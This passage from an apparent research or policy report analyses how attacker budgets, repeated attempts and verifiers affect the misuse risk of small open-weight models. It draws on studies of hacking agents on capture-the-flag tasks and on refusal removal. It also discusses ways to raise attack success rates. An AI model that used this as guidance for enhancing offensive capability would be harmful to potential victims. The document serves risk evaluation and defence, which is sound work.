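They also point out that low-skilled attackers don't have to do the difficult work themselves, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to download. This counts against one part of Zhang's proposal, which would match elicitation to the attacker's own skill, with prompts alone for the lowest tier and further training only for experts. For an open-weight model, that would understate the risk from amateurs, who can use the experts' version. For the same reason, the table above gives the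 criminal group a model without refusals, even though its members couldn't retrain one.

The argument is weaker against matching the inference budget, because one team can pay to alter a model for everyone who downloads it, but each user still has to pay for their own attempts. A realistic test of a poor, unskilled attacker would therefore combine the best version of the model and agent software that others might publish with the number of attempts this attacker could afford. The exception is when the output itself can be shared. If a rich group spends heavily to find a software flaw and publishes an exploit, other attackers can use it without running the model.

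### Falling prices and hidden guesses

A budget in dollars goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. Microsoft repeats its initial screening tests at least every six months, and Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after material changes to a model's training, tools or form of release. Neither practice helps much with a small model that is already public. If Microsoft's repeated tests gave a worrying result, it would be too late to withdraw the weights. A fall in computing prices wouldn't trigger the tests that Tse and colleagues recommend, because it doesn't change the model.

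The assessor can instead keep the attacker's budget fixed and forecast prices over the years people are likely to use the model. If the assessor expects prices to fall by 90%, the test for a $50,000 attacker should cover what $500,000 buys today, unless time or hardware sets a lower limit. The forecast could be badly wrong, but assuming that prices will stay the same is a less plausible forecast.

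Exact tiers can also make weak evidence look firm. Zhang calls the highest financial tier preliminary because data on such expensive operations are scarce. The time tiers draw on two different measures: how long terrorists spent planning, from the 272 of 1,360 cases with usable dates, and how long intruders stayed in computer networks before anyone detected them.

The two example profiles don't fit the tiers well either. Zhang places the graduate researcher in a tier for people who can run a model on their own equipment, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer AI services. Whether the researcher can run a small open-weight model could determine whether they make hundreds of private attempts or none. The criminal group is in a tier for attackers with their own purpose-built infrastructure, although it rents its machines. If the person who designed the tiers has trouble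 placing two imaginary attackers, separate assessors will probably disagree about real ones.

Even so, a flawed profile is more useful than the label "low-skilled", because readers can see the assumptions and redo the calculation. Someone who thinks the researcher would own four graphics cards can multiply the attempts by four.

Developers' incentives are a more serious problem. Fixing the profile in advance stops a developer from choosing an attacker to suit the scores, but the developer can still choose a weak attacker from the start. Zhang suggests independent audits and a public register of profiles, dated before the results are known. The auditors would check that the developer had addressed all six attributes and tested accordingly, but they would not have to judge whether the attacker was realistic. An outside body could choose the profiles instead, or developers could publish results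 for a richer and more patient attacker alongside the one they selected. The additional runs should cost little with a small model.

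## The case that small models add little risk even with large budgets

Some people think an attacker's budget hardly matters when the model is small, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The cost argument is that free weights don't help much if every use of the model is expensive. The marginal-risk argument is that attackers already have better tools, so a weak model adds almost nothing. Either could be true without the other, since a model might be cheap to run but useless to anyone who can get a better one, or expensive to run but still the best tool a particular attacker can get.

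### Ord's argument about running costs

The cost argument comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, who wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* for the research organisation Forethought in February 2025 and revised it for the think tank GovAI that October. A developer who improves a model by training it on more data pays once, and everyone who downloads the weights gets the improvement free. But when a model does better because it works longer on each task, whoever runs it pays every time. Ord called this "bring your own compute" in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

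Ord imagines that the computing used to train frontier models levels off while the computing used for each task grows a hundredfold. Downloading or stealing the weights then saves only the cost of training, which the February essay estimates is falling about fourfold a year for a given level of ability. If a model costs $100 million to train now, having the weights would save about $6 million two years from now. Anyone with the weights would still have to pay to run the model, and running it as heavily as a commercial service does would cost much more.

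Ord made a weaker claim in the October version. In February Ord assumed that training would level off near GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, and concluded that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to users and less dangerous. In October Ord raised the assumed level to GPT-5 and wrote that heavier inference would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models. Ord also added an exception for attackers who need excellent results on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons, because heavier inference makes more models good enough for them.

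That exception covers much of what worries assessors, and an appendix to the February essay helps to explain why. If we leave out the later stages of training, Ord's estimate of the computing used over a model's lifetime is:

computing ≈ N × D + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of times people use the model and I the number of tokens per use. Someone who downloads the weights pays only the running costs. For a model like GPT-4, Ord assumes D is 10 trillion and I is 1,000, so running costs overtake training costs only after 10 billion uses.

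A commercial service can reach that number, but an attacker probably won't. A thousand attempts at 50 million tokens each would use 50 billion tokens, or 0.5% of D. Because N appears in both parts of the formula, the percentage is the same for a small model trained on as much text. A scammer who held a million conversations of 10,000 tokens each would use only 10 billion tokens. Either attacker would avoid over 99% of the total computing by using the free weights.

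If each success costs $1 million to produce, most people still can't afford one, even with free weights. But Ord is mainly discussing frontier models, which are expensive to run partly because they have so many parameters. Tse and colleagues likewise describe the computing power and expertise needed to run the largest open-weight models as a barrier. A small model's tokens are much cheaper, although it may need many more of them. Under a rule of thumb in the February essay, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would need about 720 times as much inference to match the larger model.

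Ord was unsure about small models in the interview. Proliferation might get worse if people could greatly improve small, already released models by adding computing power, but Ord suggested that anyone with that much computing power could have trained their own model. The appendix weakens this argument, because a thousand long attempts take far less computing power than training does.

### Plateaus, falling costs and distillation

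A better reason to expect little from small models is that extra inference may stop helping them. Ord notes that current methods often reach plateaus that no amount of inference can overcome. In the interview, Ord said that models become incoherent when they reason for ten times as long, unless developers put a lot of work into training them to do so. If a small model's plateau is below what a harmful task requires, even a state's budget won't help. But evaluators can find the plateau only by testing with large budgets. In the revised report, Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume significant inference budgets, so it would be a mistake to use the cost argument to justify testing with small ones.

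When the interviewer suggested that running costs might fall by almost a factor of ten each year, Ord agreed that they would fall but expected them to reach a floor eventually, at a level nobody knows. These forecasts cover only the next couple of years, and attackers can keep a downloaded model for longer than that.

Distillation could reverse the cost argument. A developer could use heavy inference in the laboratory, then train a new model to give equally good answers without it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through many rounds of this process. When it searched through possible moves, it reached a rating of 5,185, well above the best human players. The trained network still reached 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional.

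Ord is cautious about whether repeated rounds would work for language models, because no lab has visibly succeeded with them. If they do work, people who download a small model will benefit from inference the developer has already paid for.

The cost argument would fail for a particular harmful task if measurements showed that a small model could complete it for a few hundred dollars per success, because that price wouldn't stop many people. The argument would also weaken if each new generation of small models needed fewer tokens for the same task, since that would suggest developers were moving the expense back into training.

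### Comparing a model with what attackers already have

An attacker who doesn't download a small model will use some other tool, and the marginal-risk argument is about how much worse that tool would be. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares open models with closed models, older technology or another relevant reference point. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level agreement that assessments of openness should use marginal risk.

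Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. They tried them on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already used Photoshop, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
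| Describe existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
| Look for added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases, including models adapted to show a specific person |
| Consider new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Few good options, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| State assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
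| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The images example counts against the view that small models add little risk. Many of the models could run on a phone. They didn't need frontier capability to add considerable risk, because people with little skill could adapt them to a particular victim.

The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumes that the balance between attackers and defenders won't change dramatically as models improve. Since then, GLM-5.2 has completed part of AISI's simulated network attack, so an assessor should repeat the analysis instead of relying on the old conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and give falling inference costs as an example of a changed assumption that could alter an assessment.

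They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six analyzed the risk incompletely. Those six studies don't show that open models add risk, but that isn't evidence that the risk is low.

### How developers use the comparison

Wallace and colleagues used marginal risk to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. On external biology tests, their fine-tuned version of the 120-billion-parameter model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model already available. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

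They also tried spending more on inference by having several copies of the model answer each biology question and choosing the most common answer, but this didn't improve the scores. This is some evidence that a larger budget adds little in biology, but it covers only one method and a model too large to count as small here. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make, and the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do with a verifier.

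Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing an open model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one that matches them should go through standard tests. They ask only for light measures, such as a simplified evaluation and industry self-governance, for models well below the best closed models. Most small models would fall in this last group, and the framework's main provisions don't cover them because it is limited to open models near the frontier.

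However, light measures can conflict with the lower danger thresholds that Tse and colleagues want for open models. Suppose a closed model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale and an open one at 80. While the frontier is at 90, a small model at 60 is both well below the frontier and under the threshold for open models. If the frontier later reaches 150, a small model at 95 is still well below it but has passed that threshold, which a light evaluation might not reveal.

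An assessor should therefore check the absolute threshold before using a model's distance from the frontier to reduce testing. Tse and colleagues would account for how well a society can withstand the harm, so the threshold could also move as defences improve and a given capability becomes less dangerous.

### Fixed skill levels

If a harmful task requires a fixed level of skill, a small model becomes dangerous when it reaches that level, even if the best models are far ahead by then. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months. Small models presumably trail by more, but they are improving too.

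Supporters of the marginal-risk argument can reply that larger models will have reached the same level earlier, so attackers won't have needed to wait for a small one. This is a good reply if attackers can use the larger models. Closed models come with refusals and monitoring, although Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work. A large open model usually needs rented hardware or a hosting service. Hosting services know which models their customers are running and could help developers watch for misuse, but nobody can monitor a small model this way when it runs on the user's own graphics card.

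How much risk a small model adds depends on the attacker. A criminal group that already runs a large open model on rented machines may gain almost nothing, but a lone attacker who can't safely rent machines may gain a lot from a small model, even though it is less capable.

### Small steps and weak baselines

Each release also changes the baseline for the next one. If a new model is slightly more dangerous than the best existing alternative, an assessor may reasonably approve it, and it then becomes the baseline for the next assessment. If each of 20 releases raises the chance of some harm by 3% over the last, the total increase is about 81%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date would also reveal the increase. The objection doesn't apply to a small model that is worse than the alternatives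 for every attacker, because releasing it adds no risk.

A more serious problem is that nobody may know how dangerous the existing models are. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse but not the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do. That error was cautious because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Evaluators who test both the new and existing models too lightly can instead make the new one look less dangerous by comparison.

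Suppose an existing model completes a harmful task in 0.05% of attempts and a new one in 0.5%. If attempts are independent, the difference between them depends heavily on the budget:

| Attempts | Existing model succeeds at least once | New model succeeds at least once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | 60 points |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | under 1 point |

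A comparison at one budget can't show that a model adds little risk at every budget. For an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts, the new model turns a likely failure into a near-certain success, but an evaluator who stops at 12 could easily conclude that it adds little risk. An attacker who can afford 10,000 would probably succeed with either model, though the old one would cost about ten times as much per success.

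Good baselines are also rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Testing every alternative available to attackers would take a lot of work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that there are thousands of models and that tests involving modified weights can be especially expensive.

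To test the marginal-risk argument properly, an evaluator would give a small model and the attacker's best real alternative the same budget, elicitation effort and harmful task. The argument fails for that attacker if the small model does better at even one budget the attacker could afford, or if it does about as well while being much harder to detect. Real incidents could also count against the argument. If malicious users kept choosing small local models when they could easily have used larger ones, the small models would probably have some advantage over the alternatives.

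## How much repeated attempts add to small models on cyber tasks

All three views depend on the shape of a small model's capability curve. Testing a few attempts is enough if the curve flattens early, but understates what a patient attacker could do if it keeps rising. AISI found that older, weaker models gained less from long runs. But a user can also use an inference budget for many separate attempts, and small models seem to gain much more from those.

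### Early results from programming and mathematics

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper from Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, went from solving 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems to 7.1%. Pythia-160M, less than a tenth of that size, went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. Some of the mathematics gain may be luck, since 10,000 guesses at a short numerical answer will sometimes hit it by chance.

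Repeated attempts don't help a model that has practically no chance of solving a problem on any single attempt. The team tried eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on the programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. The team suspected that the models' training had included too little code.

For most models and tasks, the team could describe the results with a simple curve:

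share of problems solved ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results, normally both negative. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and the share solved approaches 100%, more and more slowly. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways from one another. A sideways shift on that scale multiplies the number of attempts, so a weaker model would need some fixed multiple of the attempts that a stronger model in the same family needs to solve the same share. On this evidence, a small model may eventually solve as large a share as a large model does.

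The best use of a fixed computing budget depended on the task, however. When the team gave two Llama 3 models the same total budget, the 8-billion-parameter model solved more than the 70-billion-parameter one on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

The gains also depend on recognising the right answer. When attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of mathematics problems for which Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the automatic methods tested for picking an answer, such as taking the most common one, rose by less than one percentage point.

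### A 32-billion-parameter model with $36 of computing

In most of those tests, a model only had to write out an answer, whereas hacking usually requires an agent that runs commands and reacts to the results. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Princeton University, tested repeated attempts by such an agent. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which counts as small here.

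The study's main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The study excluded ten tasks that the agent could not solve for technical reasons, such as missing files. Of the remaining 90, 54 were used to improve the agent and 36 to test it. Each attempt lasted up to 20 rounds, and in each round the model issued a command and read the result. The agent solved 58% of the test tasks on the first attempt.

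They then asked how far an adversary could raise that score with 8 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. Renting one for that long cost less than $36. The adversary got no help from human experts or stronger models, so any improvement had to come from the model itself and from feedback on whether it had solved a task. Wei and colleagues considered five ways to improve the agent:

- making more separate attempts
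- allowing more rounds in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions for a task after each failure
- training the model further on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the workflow, meaning the sequence of steps the agent follows

The table converts their counts of failed tasks into counts of solved tasks and shows which improvements are still available to an attacker who has only one chance at a target.

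| Improvement | Tasks solved before (of 36) | Tasks solved after | Gain | Available with only one chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | 20.9 | 29.0 | 22.5 points | No |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 3.1 points | Yes |
| Ten attempts with revised instructions | 19.8 | 29.3 | 26.4 points | No |
| Further training on 33 successful runs | 19.8 | 19.2 | −1.7 points | Yes |
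| Two revisions of the workflow | 19.8 | 22.8 | 8.3 points | Yes |

Wei and colleagues' headline improvement of more than 40% is relative to the first-attempt score. The score rose from 58% to just over 81%, or about 23 percentage points. This gain came from the best single method, revising the instructions, rather than from all five methods combined. The $36 covered all 36 tasks, so the cost was about $1 per task.

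Plain repetition did nearly as well. The second attempt added about 10 points, going from two attempts to four added 6, and from four to eight added 5. Each further attempt added less, but McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it is below 0.3 points, and the last doubling added more than 15 times that. Fitting the curve from *Large Language Monkeys* to the scores for one and ten attempts gives about 87% for 33 attempts, the most the $36 would cover, though this is a rough extrapolation from only two scores.

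The agent still had not solved about 7 of the 36 tasks after ten attempts. If it had a 58% chance of solving each task, ten independent attempts would have solved practically all of them. Many tasks were easy for the model and a few were nearly impossible, and repetition mostly helped with those in between.

Wei and colleagues rank revised instructions above plain repetition and conclude that even a pass@k score can understate the danger. Their evidence is fairly weak. After ten attempts, the agent failed 6.7 tasks with revised instructions and 7.0 without them. Without revisions, the same agent averaged 15.1 failures in one batch of single attempts and 16.2 in another, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. The budget also allowed 33 plain attempts at each task but only 15 with revisions.

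Longer attempts helped much less, and the gains stopped at 40 rounds. The agent often got stuck. In one 60-round attempt, it repeated essentially the same message from the fifth round until the attempt ended.

The results of further training are harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues report that a lightly trained version of the model did better on the test tasks, but their counts show slightly more failures in an average attempt. More training also made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. For an attacker who trains a small model and then runs it many times, this smaller benefit from repetition may offset part of the gain from training.

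Redesigning the workflow gave a clearer gain, largely because the agent stopped producing commands in a format its software couldn't read. Nine revisions did no better than two and would have cost more than $36.

The same model was much weaker on harder puzzles. With one 20-round attempt per task, it solved between two and three of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from more advanced hacking competitions, and between six and seven of 200 tasks from a New York University competition. Increasing the rounds from 10 to 30 added fewer than two solved tasks on the university set. Fewer attempts ended because the rounds ran out, but more ended because the agent exceeded its input limit or produced unreadable commands. Repeated attempts also raised the very low scores on both sets, with diminishing returns.

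### When a failed attempt changes the target

Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that reset after a failure, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, and targets that don't, such as a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. On a target that doesn't reset, the attacker largely can't use plain repetition or revised instructions, and the best of the remaining methods added about 8 points instead of more than 20.

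Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, argues that evaluators should assess the two situations separately. A single score hides the difference, which can be very large when an attack has several stages. Suppose an attack has five stages and the model completes each with a probability of 50%:

| What happens after a failed stage | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| The whole attack ends | 0.5^5 ≈ 3% |
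| The model gets three tries at each stage | (1 − 0.5^3)^5 ≈ 51% |
| The model gets ten tries at each stage | (1 − 0.5^10)^5 ≈ 99.5% |

The model's ability is the same in every row. To tell which row applies, an evaluator needs to know how the target responds to failure, not just the model's chance of completing one stage.

Attackers can also benefit from repeated attempts when each target allows only one. An attacker who can copy a target can fail repeatedly on the copy and then attack the real one once. An attacker who doesn't care which of many organisations they break into can make one attempt against each. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, attacking 300 organisations this way yields about three successes on average. Blocking repeated attempts therefore protects a particular organisation much better than it protects the whole group.

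### Longer attempts by newer models

The 32-billion-parameter model gained little from longer attempts, but it dates from 2024, and some newer models gain more. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a range of models three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks, limiting each attempt to $2.10 of computing for most models.

Most models solved nearly all the tasks they were going to solve within about 50 calls per task, where each call runs a command or a piece of code. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, was still solving additional tasks after more than 800 calls. It averaged 145 calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, the model with the highest score. On hacking puzzles, taking many more steps can apparently make up for the steps being worse.

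Kassianik and colleagues estimated the effect of a smaller budget by replaying finished attempts and counting each one as a failure if it had cost more than $0.80 before it succeeded. Compared with that limit, the full budget added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2.6 for GPT-5.5. The method is reasonable because the agents didn't know their budgets, so they had no reason to work differently under a tighter one. But a replay can't show what would happen above $2.10, and it measures the effect of longer attempts rather than additional ones.

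Their results also show that a curve can be flat for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it had already solved 91.5% of the tasks for $0.80 or less. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nothing because Kassianik and colleagues had stopped its attempts at $0.75, so there was no further spending to replay. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% because it refused to continue in 106 of 117 attempts. It scored 87.2% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, although other things may also have changed. Similarly, if a small open-weight model's curve is flat because the model refuses, an attacker who removes the refusals will see a different curve.

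More spending helped with some kinds of security work more than others. Kassianik and colleagues also had models investigate a simulated intrusion by searching a company's logs. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They suggest that the agent had often already missed the crucial evidence when it reached the lower limit, so it spent the extra money on more searches of the wrong kind.

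Another defensive test produced a different result. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on CTI-REALM, a benchmark in which an agent reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it. Normally, an agent that reaches the limit of 70 messages is stopped and scores zero for the whole task, even if it has completed some stages. Garg and colleagues raised the limit to 300.

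Raising the message limit changed the ranking. Kimi K3 led at 70 messages with a score of 0.69 out of 1, and GLM-5.3-flash led at the higher limit with 0.74. The new order at the top is uncertain, because a complete rerun of GLM-5.3-flash scored about 0.70, which would have put it third. The change is clearer further down, where DeepSeek V4 Flash had run out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks and rose from 0.51 to 0.62 once it could finish them all.

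Part of that gain comes from the scoring rule, since an agent that needed 71 messages would go from zero to full credit if the limit were raised by one message. The gain is still a useful warning for evaluators of hacking tools, who also use hard limits. A low limit penalises slow models more than fast ones, and an attacker running a model privately may not mind waiting.

### Relative and absolute gains

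Researchers often report gains from a larger budget as percentages of the starting score, which makes studies hard to compare. The table gives both relative and absolute gains, and includes Suvarna and colleagues' result for ordinary computer tasks.

| Study | Model and size | Task | Increase in budget | Score before and after | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Monkeys* | Gemma-2B, 2 billion | Programming contests | 1 to 10,000 attempts | 0.02% to 7.1% | 7 points | over 300-fold |
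| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, 9 billion | Ordinary command-line tasks | 1 to 32 attempts | 21.6% to 56.2% | 35 points | 160% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | School hacking puzzles | 1 to 10 attempts | 58.1% to 80.6% | 22 points | 39% |
| Kassianik and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, size not given | Advanced hacking puzzles | $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10 points | 13% |
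| Garg and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, size not given | Writing detection rules | 70 to 250 messages | 0.51 to 0.62 | 11 points | 22% |

Gemma-2B had the largest relative gain, more than 300-fold, but the smallest absolute gain, and it still failed 93% of the problems. Relative gains are biggest for models that start near zero, so a figure such as "40% better" is little help in judging danger without the starting score.

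A small absolute gain on a benchmark can still matter to an attacker, who usually needs to solve one particular task. Gemma-2B's 7-point gain comes from problems that it almost never solved in one attempt but solved at least once in 10,000. If a dangerous task were among them, the average over the other tasks would be irrelevant. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average.

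### From puzzles to real intrusions

Hacking puzzles differ from real targets in ways that mostly make a larger budget look more useful. A puzzle always has a solution, but a real system may have no flaw that the model could find in any number of attempts. The model also learns at once when it has solved a puzzle, and nobody is watching for intruders. The tasks in InterCode CTF are for high-school students, so an 81% score there doesn't imply that the model could break into a well-defended company.

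Models may also have seen solutions to public puzzles in training. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this on their log-investigation test by removing the logs and all tools, and GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points from the questions alone. They didn't report a similar check for Cybench. If a model remembers a solution, its first attempt will overstate its ability and a larger budget will add less, so memorization could bias the curve in either direction.

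These experiments also underestimate real attackers in other ways. Wei and colleagues gave their adversary no web access or human help, and they note that real attackers could have both, along with better training methods. For example, a person reading the failed attempts might notice in a minute that the agent was repeating itself.

The puzzle results probably apply best to work an attacker can do privately, such as searching a downloaded program for flaws. They apply least to a long attack on a monitored network, where a larger budget may just give the defender more chances to notice.

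### How few tests use small models

Most of the recent evidence comes from models that are large or of unreported size. DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheap to use, but a cheap model can still be far too big for a single graphics card if it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token but keeps all of them in memory. Kassianik and colleagues tested other inexpensive models, including Qwen 3.5 Flash, which solved 35.9% of the Cybench tasks, and GLM 4.7 Flash, which solved 25.6%. They published only total scores for these two, so readers can't tell whether a larger budget would help.

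Few tests from 2026 measure how models under 40 billion parameters respond to a larger inference budget on security tasks. Garg and colleagues tested five such models, whose scores varied widely. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.68, level with the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.27. Each model attempted each task only once, so the study can't show how much repeated attempts would add.

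Raising the message limit on each attempt may do little for some small models because they submit an answer before reaching it. Gemma-4-31B never used all 70 messages, so a limit of 300 could not have changed its score. Qwen3.8-27B searched the logs an average of 12.3 times per task, while gpt-oss-20b searched only 2.7 times and found nothing at all in 36% of tasks. When a model submits a poor answer early, an attacker would do better to start a new attempt than to raise the limit.

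Small models can also use more compute within each message. When Garg and colleagues let Gemma-4-31B write out its reasoning before acting, its score at the normal limit rose from 0.39 to 0.52. The score of the slightly smaller Gemma-4-26B-A4B rose from 0.35 to 0.47. Both models have this setting turned off by default, so an evaluator who left the settings unchanged would have missed a gain about as large as the one DeepSeek V4 Flash got from extra messages.

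*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a test on a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for one narrow task, gaining full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account, and rewarded it for succeeding in fewer rounds. They measure success as a function of the budget:

success within r rounds = runs that succeed by round r ÷ all runs

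This is a capability curve for a single attempt, with rounds as the unit. Training of this kind is meant to make the curve rise earlier, so an attacker would spend more in advance and less on each success. The untrained model's curve could badly understate what the same small model can do after specialised training, at least on that one task.

Wei and colleagues made the closest direct measurement so far of repeated hacking attempts by a small model, running one model from 2024 12 times on each task. Twelve runs are too few to distinguish a task the model can never solve from one it would solve once in a few hundred attempts. Running a current model such as Qwen3.8-27B several hundred times on each task would help separate the two.

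## Which attackers can check what the model produces

Making many attempts helps an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. A 32-billion-parameter model gained over 20 points from repeated attempts at the school hacking puzzles, where a program checked every answer. Attackers outside a test may not have such a program. How much they gain from a large inference budget depends on how long each check takes, how much it costs, how often it is wrong and whether anyone else notices it.

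### The arithmetic of a faulty check

According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most research on choosing the best of many outputs assumes an accurate verifier, which people rarely have. Even a small verifier error rate makes a large difference when good outputs are rare.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are right, and the attacker's check accepts all of them but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 are right and 990 are wrong, and the check accepts about 50 of the wrong ones. The attacker now has about 60 outputs that look good, of which only 10, or 17%, work. Drawing 10,000 outputs gives about 600 that look good and 100 that work, which is still 17%. In general:

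share of accepted outputs that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all outputs that are right, t is the share of right outputs the check accepts, and f is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, derives the same relationship for a check that accepts every right answer.

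Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how the number of attempts affects someone who can use only one output and picks it at random from those the check accepts. With the same 1% and 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Outputs drawn | Chance of using a right one, perfect check | Chance of using a right one, faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
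| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

With ten outputs, the faulty check is almost as good as a perfect one. After 100 outputs, the attacker has nearly all the available benefit, and another 900 add less than a tenth of a percentage point. An evaluator who scores 1,000 attempts with a perfect check would therefore greatly overestimate this attacker.

The 17% ceiling applies only to an attacker who can try just one output. If outputs fail independently, an attacker who can try five accepted outputs has a 60% chance that at least one works, and ten tries raise this to 84%. A faulty check can still be a useful filter when a failed try has minor consequences for the attacker.

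### Weaker models and the same check

The same check gives worse results with a weaker model because more of the outputs are wrong. If 20% of the model's outputs were right, 83% of the outputs the check accepted would be right, compared with only 2% if the model were right 0.1% of the time.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in real programming tasks. They had models write short programs for two benchmarks, accepted the programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, and then ran those through much more thorough tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, even with unlimited attempts.

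They also found that if a bad program does the user four times as much harm as a good program is worth, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved are mostly hard ones, where accepted programs are more likely to be wrong. In their figures, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, was right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. That makes 96% of accepted programs right on easy tasks but only 37% on hard ones.

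A bad output could do an attacker almost no harm if it fails on their own computer, or a great deal if it alerts the victim or wastes months of laboratory work. The best number of attempts therefore depends on the attack, so five is not a general limit. The experiments covered only short programs and older models. There is a ceiling whenever a check accepts some wrong outputs, but there is none with a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs.

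Iyengar repeated part of this analysis in October 2026 and found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to detect. A check may therefore catch a small model's errors unusually well. If it accepted 1.5% of wrong outputs instead of 5%, 40% of the accepted outputs in the example above would be right instead of 17%. Evaluators can't assume that a check's error rate with one model holds for another.

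### Ways to improve a check

Two independent checks that each accept 5% of wrong outputs would together raise the 17% to 80%, but real checks often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's study of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one hardly changed the results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it added 4.8 points when the model had produced 64 candidate answers. An attacker who can't assess an answer may therefore get some help from other models, but can't count on it.

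A large budget also lets an attacker use a stricter check. Suppose 1% of outputs are right, and a check accepts a tenth of those but only one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted outputs would be right, but the attacker would have to generate about 900 outputs for each one accepted. When attempts are cheap, rejecting good outputs is a minor problem because the attacker can produce more.

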